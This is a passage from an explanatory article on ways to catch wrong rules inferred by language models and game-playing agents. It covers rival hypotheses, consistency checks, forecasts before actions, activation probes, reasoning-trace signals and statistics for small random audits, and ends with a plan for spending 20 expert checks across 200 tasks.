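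Lee and colleagues tested this on photos of land birds and water birds, using training data where the background always matched the bird. They measured accuracy on the worst-performing combination of bird and background. Their method reached 82.4% with two heads and 16 labels. An ordinary pair of networks reached 34.8%, and using extra labels to choose the better of the two raised this only to 36.0%, because neither was a good alternative.

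Asking a language model for its best rule ten times may likewise produce ten versions of the same rule. It is better to ask for a rule that fits every result and differs from those already listed. The number-game experiments showed that models also choose more useful tests when they have a list of alternative rules.

The method fails if the true rule isn't on the list. If the true rule in the table's example were "three numbers in order, rising or falling", the two checks would lead the player to conclude, with apparent certainty, that it was "increasing". All three listed rules predict a no for 6-4-2, but the answer would be yes, which would refute all three. An occasional check on a case where all the listed rules agree is therefore worthwhile.

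### Looking for contradictions

If two answers contradict each other, at least one is wrong, even if nobody knows which. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, turned this into a general method. The tester finds questions whose true answers must be related in a known way, asks them separately, and looks for answers that break the relation. For example, the probabilities of an event and its opposite must add up to 100%, and the men's 100-metre record forecast for a later year can't be slower than the one forecast for an earlier year.

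GPT-4's probabilities for an event and its opposite should add up to 100%, but in 11% of pairs the total was off by more than 20 points. In 78 of 1,560 cases, GPT-3.5 denied a suspect bail but granted it when the researchers made the suspect's criminal record worse. These models are long out of date, but looking for contradictions between a model's answers also works on systems that are better than any person. Leela Chess Zero, a chess program, should evaluate a position without pawns or castling the same way after someone rotates the board. In about one in 1,100 positions, its evaluations differed by more than 0.5 on a scale from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. A search targeting such failures found up to nine times as many as random sampling.

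The same method works for hidden rules. If the rule is "add two", then 3-5-7 must fit it. So if a model gives "add two" a 90% chance of being the rule but gives 3-5-7 only a 60% chance of fitting the rule, at least one of those estimates is wrong, though we can't tell which from the contradiction alone. The losing player in Wason's game would probably have passed this check, because consistent answers may all follow from the same false rule.

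Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, measured contradictions by the profit that someone could guarantee by betting against the forecasts. For probabilities *p* and *q* of an event and its opposite, the profit is

−2 ln(√(*p*(1 − *q*)) + √((1 − *p*)*q*))

The measure is zero when *p* and *q* add up to one. It is about 0.01 when they are 50% and 60%, and the researchers chose that value as the threshold for failing a check. The measure penalises contradictions near 0% or 100% more heavily.

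Across models from 2024, forecasters that contradicted themselves less were also more accurate, and for some of the ten kinds of check the correlation exceeded 0.9. This helps a tester choose between forecasters, but it doesn't show which of a forecaster's answers are wrong. When Paleka and colleagues adjusted a forecaster's answers to remove contradictions, it improved on the checks used for the adjustment but not on other checks, and its forecasts didn't become more accurate. A developer who trains a model to pass these checks may therefore lose a useful warning sign without fixing the errors.

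### Forecasts before actions

If an agent in a game has to predict the result of each action, every action can test its theory.

If an agent completes a level once in a hundred attempts, the completion signal provides only 0.08 bits per attempt on average, as calculated earlier. Suppose the agent also predicts the result of each of 30 moves with 90% confidence. Each result provides 0.47 bits on average, or 14 bits over the attempt if the results are independent. Not all of this information is about the rule, but it is far more feedback than the completion signal provides. If a false theory wrongly predicts one move in ten on average, it has a 4% chance of predicting all 30 moves correctly.

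If an agent is 90% confident in each of 30 predictions and that confidence is accurate, it should miss about three and has less than a 1% chance of missing eight or more. Eight misses are therefore good evidence that it is overconfident, even if nobody knows the true rule.

EvoBelief, the system from Wang and colleagues that stores beliefs as refutable claims, works partly in this way. In one household task, an agent without learned rules was holding a mug across the kitchen from the fridge and predicted that the command to cool the mug would work. The game returned "Nothing happens," and the agent ran out of turns without recovering. EvoBelief had learned from cooling bread and lettuce that the agent must stand at the open fridge, so it walked there first and finished in ten decisions. The first agent had received the same kind of warning but didn't change its belief.

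The agent has to make a specific prediction before seeing the result. Before each experiment, EvoBelief specifies which results would support the claim and which would refute it. If the required condition didn't occur, the result counts neither for nor against the claim. In a simulated reactor laboratory, the system had to find a numerical law connecting a property of a crystal with the reactor setting it needed. It compared rival laws, then used the remaining one to predict the result for a crystal it hadn't tried. With GPT-5.4, it completed 10 of 12 ordinary tasks and 7 of 12 harder ones, while the three other agents completed none. Those agents differed from EvoBelief in several ways, so predictions may account for only part of the gain.

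Checking a model's predictions of the next observation can fail to reveal a false belief about the goal. In the ARC-AGI-3 game cn04, Opus 4.7 knew how to rotate and place a shape but was wrong about where the shapes had to go. It could have predicted the results of many of its moves correctly and still lost. To test its belief about the goal, it would have had to predict that a certain arrangement would end the level.

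Forecasts also test only the situations an agent visits. Shindo's team partly solved this by starting from saved games and trying actions the agent would not have chosen. This requires an environment that the tester can save and restore.

### Activations and reasoning traces

A model might contain signs of an error that don't appear in its answer. An *activation probe* is a small classifier used to check for such signs in the model's *activations*, the numbers its network computes while producing the answer. To build one, the tester collects answers already marked right or wrong, records the activations for each, and trains the classifier to tell the two groups apart.

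Tan and colleagues tried this on the errors that repeated sampling misses. The table gives AUROC for Llama-3.1-8B on science questions. The second and third probes were trained on trivia questions instead.

| Method | Self-consistent errors | Varying errors |
|---|---|---|
| semantic entropy | 0.46 | 0.88 |
| probe trained on science questions | 0.79 | 0.92 |
| probe trained on trivia | 0.73 | 0.91 |
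| the same, plus a second model's activations | 0.83 | 0.94 |

Probes detected the self-consistent errors much better than semantic entropy did, and adding a second model that read the same answers improved detection further. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports a similar gap on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, where semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.58 and probes had 0.77 to 0.92.

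But a probe may fail on new kinds of questions. Farquhar and colleagues trained a simple probe on 400 examples and found that it did worse on questions from a different source. On average it did worse than semantic entropy. An expert who can check only 20 rules can't supply enough examples to train a probe, and a probe trained on trivia may not recognise a badly tested rule. All three studies used questions with known answers, mostly factual ones, so they don't show how well probes detect wrong rules inferred from a few results. The tester also needs access to the model's activations, which companies seldom give.

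Signs of doubt in a visible reasoning trace are unreliable too. Althoubi compared 12 signals, including the length of the trace and the number of hedging words. Length separated right from wrong answers almost perfectly on one benchmark, with an AUROC of 0.965. But for the smaller Qwen3 model, a high probability for the words of the final answer was a sign of a right answer when the model didn't use reasoning and a wrong answer when it did. Althoubi also weighted answers in the vote by such signals, but in 280 combinations of method, model and benchmark, this never reliably beat a plain majority vote.

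The content of a trace may be more useful than its tone. A tester can search the record for any trial that could have shown the model's rule to be wrong. The losing player's record, for example, contains no such trial for the rule "add two". The explanation in a trace is less reliable, because a model may settle on its choice before it finishes writing its reasons, as the maze experiments suggested.

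### What 20 random checks can show

Only known answers can reveal how many errors all these methods have missed. If a share *p* of a large set of answers is wrong, the chance of finding no errors in *n* random checks is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% for 20 checks gives

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) = 13.9%

After 20 checks without an error, the tester can say with 95% confidence that no more than about 14% of the answers are wrong. One error in 20 raises the limit to 22%, and two raise it to 28%. Getting the limit below 5% takes 59 checks without an error, and below 1% takes 299. If the set has only 200 answers, the limit after 20 checks without an error is slightly lower, at 26 wrong answers (13%).

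Zhang and colleagues recommend checking a small labelled sample before relying on consistency in a new field. If the error rate among consistent answers were 5.8%, as in their data, 20 checks would find no errors 30% of the time. A sample of that size with no errors can therefore rule out a very high error rate, but not a moderate one.

The tester must also choose which answers to sample. Suppose the model claims at least 90% confidence in 120 of its 200 rules. A random sample of 20 from all 200 would contain about 12 of these, and if all 12 were right, up to about 22% of the confident rules could still be wrong. Taking all 20 from the confident group lowers that limit to about 14%, or slightly less because the group is small. This is the better audit for someone who will act only on the confident rules.

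Auditing only the confident rules leaves the other 80 unchecked, so the tester can't calculate an overall error rate. The tester would have to audit both groups to find out whether the confident rules are right more often than the others.

Auditors should also expect some errors among confident answers. If a well-calibrated model states exactly 90% confidence in each answer, 20 checks will find two errors on average and none only 12% of the time. Five or more errors would occur about 4% of the time, so finding that many would suggest overconfidence. If the model states 99% confidence, two errors would be enough to suggest overconfidence, since a calibrated model would make two or more in 20 answers less than 2% of the time.

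### Comparing the methods

| Method | Known answers needed | Main cost | Errors it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated answers | none | about ten answers per task | the same wrong answer every time |
| Other models | none | running each model on every task | mistakes the models share |
| Rival rules | one for each deciding case | producing real alternatives | every listed rule is wrong |
| Consistency checks | none | writing related questions | a false rule applied consistently |
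| Forecasts | only what the environment returns | a prediction before each action | wrong goals and untried situations |
| Activation probes | hundreds, for training | access to the model's activations | errors unlike those in training |
| Reasoning traces | none | reading time | causes that the trace leaves out |
| Random audits | one per check | expert time | rare errors |

### A plan for 200 tasks and 20 checks

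Suppose the screening methods flag 50 of the 200 rules because the model's answers varied, another model disagreed, two answers conflicted or forecasts failed. The other 150 look settled. If 34% of the flagged rules and 6% of the others are wrong, close to the rates for inconsistent and consistent answers in the finance study, there are 17 errors among the flagged rules and 9 among the others.

| Where all 20 checks go | Errors found on average |
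|---|---|
| flagged rules | 6.8 |
| a random sample of all 200 | 2.6 |
| settled rules | 1.2 |

Checking the flagged rules finds the most errors. But the tester already has reason to doubt those rules, and can often learn more about them without the expert. The nine errors among the settled rules are more dangerous, because nothing has warned anyone about them. The expert's time is therefore better spent mostly on the settled group:

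1. **Run the cheap methods on all 200 tasks.** For each task, ask for the rule five times, ask a second model, and request two other rules that fit the same results. Record the model's confidence before anyone checks an answer.
2. **Send the 50 flagged rules back for more trials.** The model should try inputs on which the rival rules differ. If it can't run such a trial safely, mark the rule as unresolved and don't rely on it.
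3. **Check 15 settled rules chosen at random.** The expert should work out the right output for an input on which the model's rule and its closest rival disagree. A wrong rule would often pass on a random input.
4. **Keep five checks in reserve.** If the first 15 find an error, look for its cause and search the other settled tasks for the same weakness. If they find none, check five more settled rules at random.

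The search in the last step can make one check useful for many tasks. In BBQ-Bench, for example, GPT-4.1 went wrong because nearly all the strings it tested were sorted. Once an expert found that error, a simple program could list every other task in which the model tried only sorted strings, and the reserved checks could go to those.

If all 20 checks of settled rules find no errors, the tester can be 95% confident that at most 19 of the 150 are wrong. If nine are wrong, as assumed, all 20 checks would miss them about 27% of the time. If the tester instead uses the five reserved checks to follow up an error, only the 15 random checks count toward the estimated error rate, because the tester chose the other five rules for already looking suspicious.
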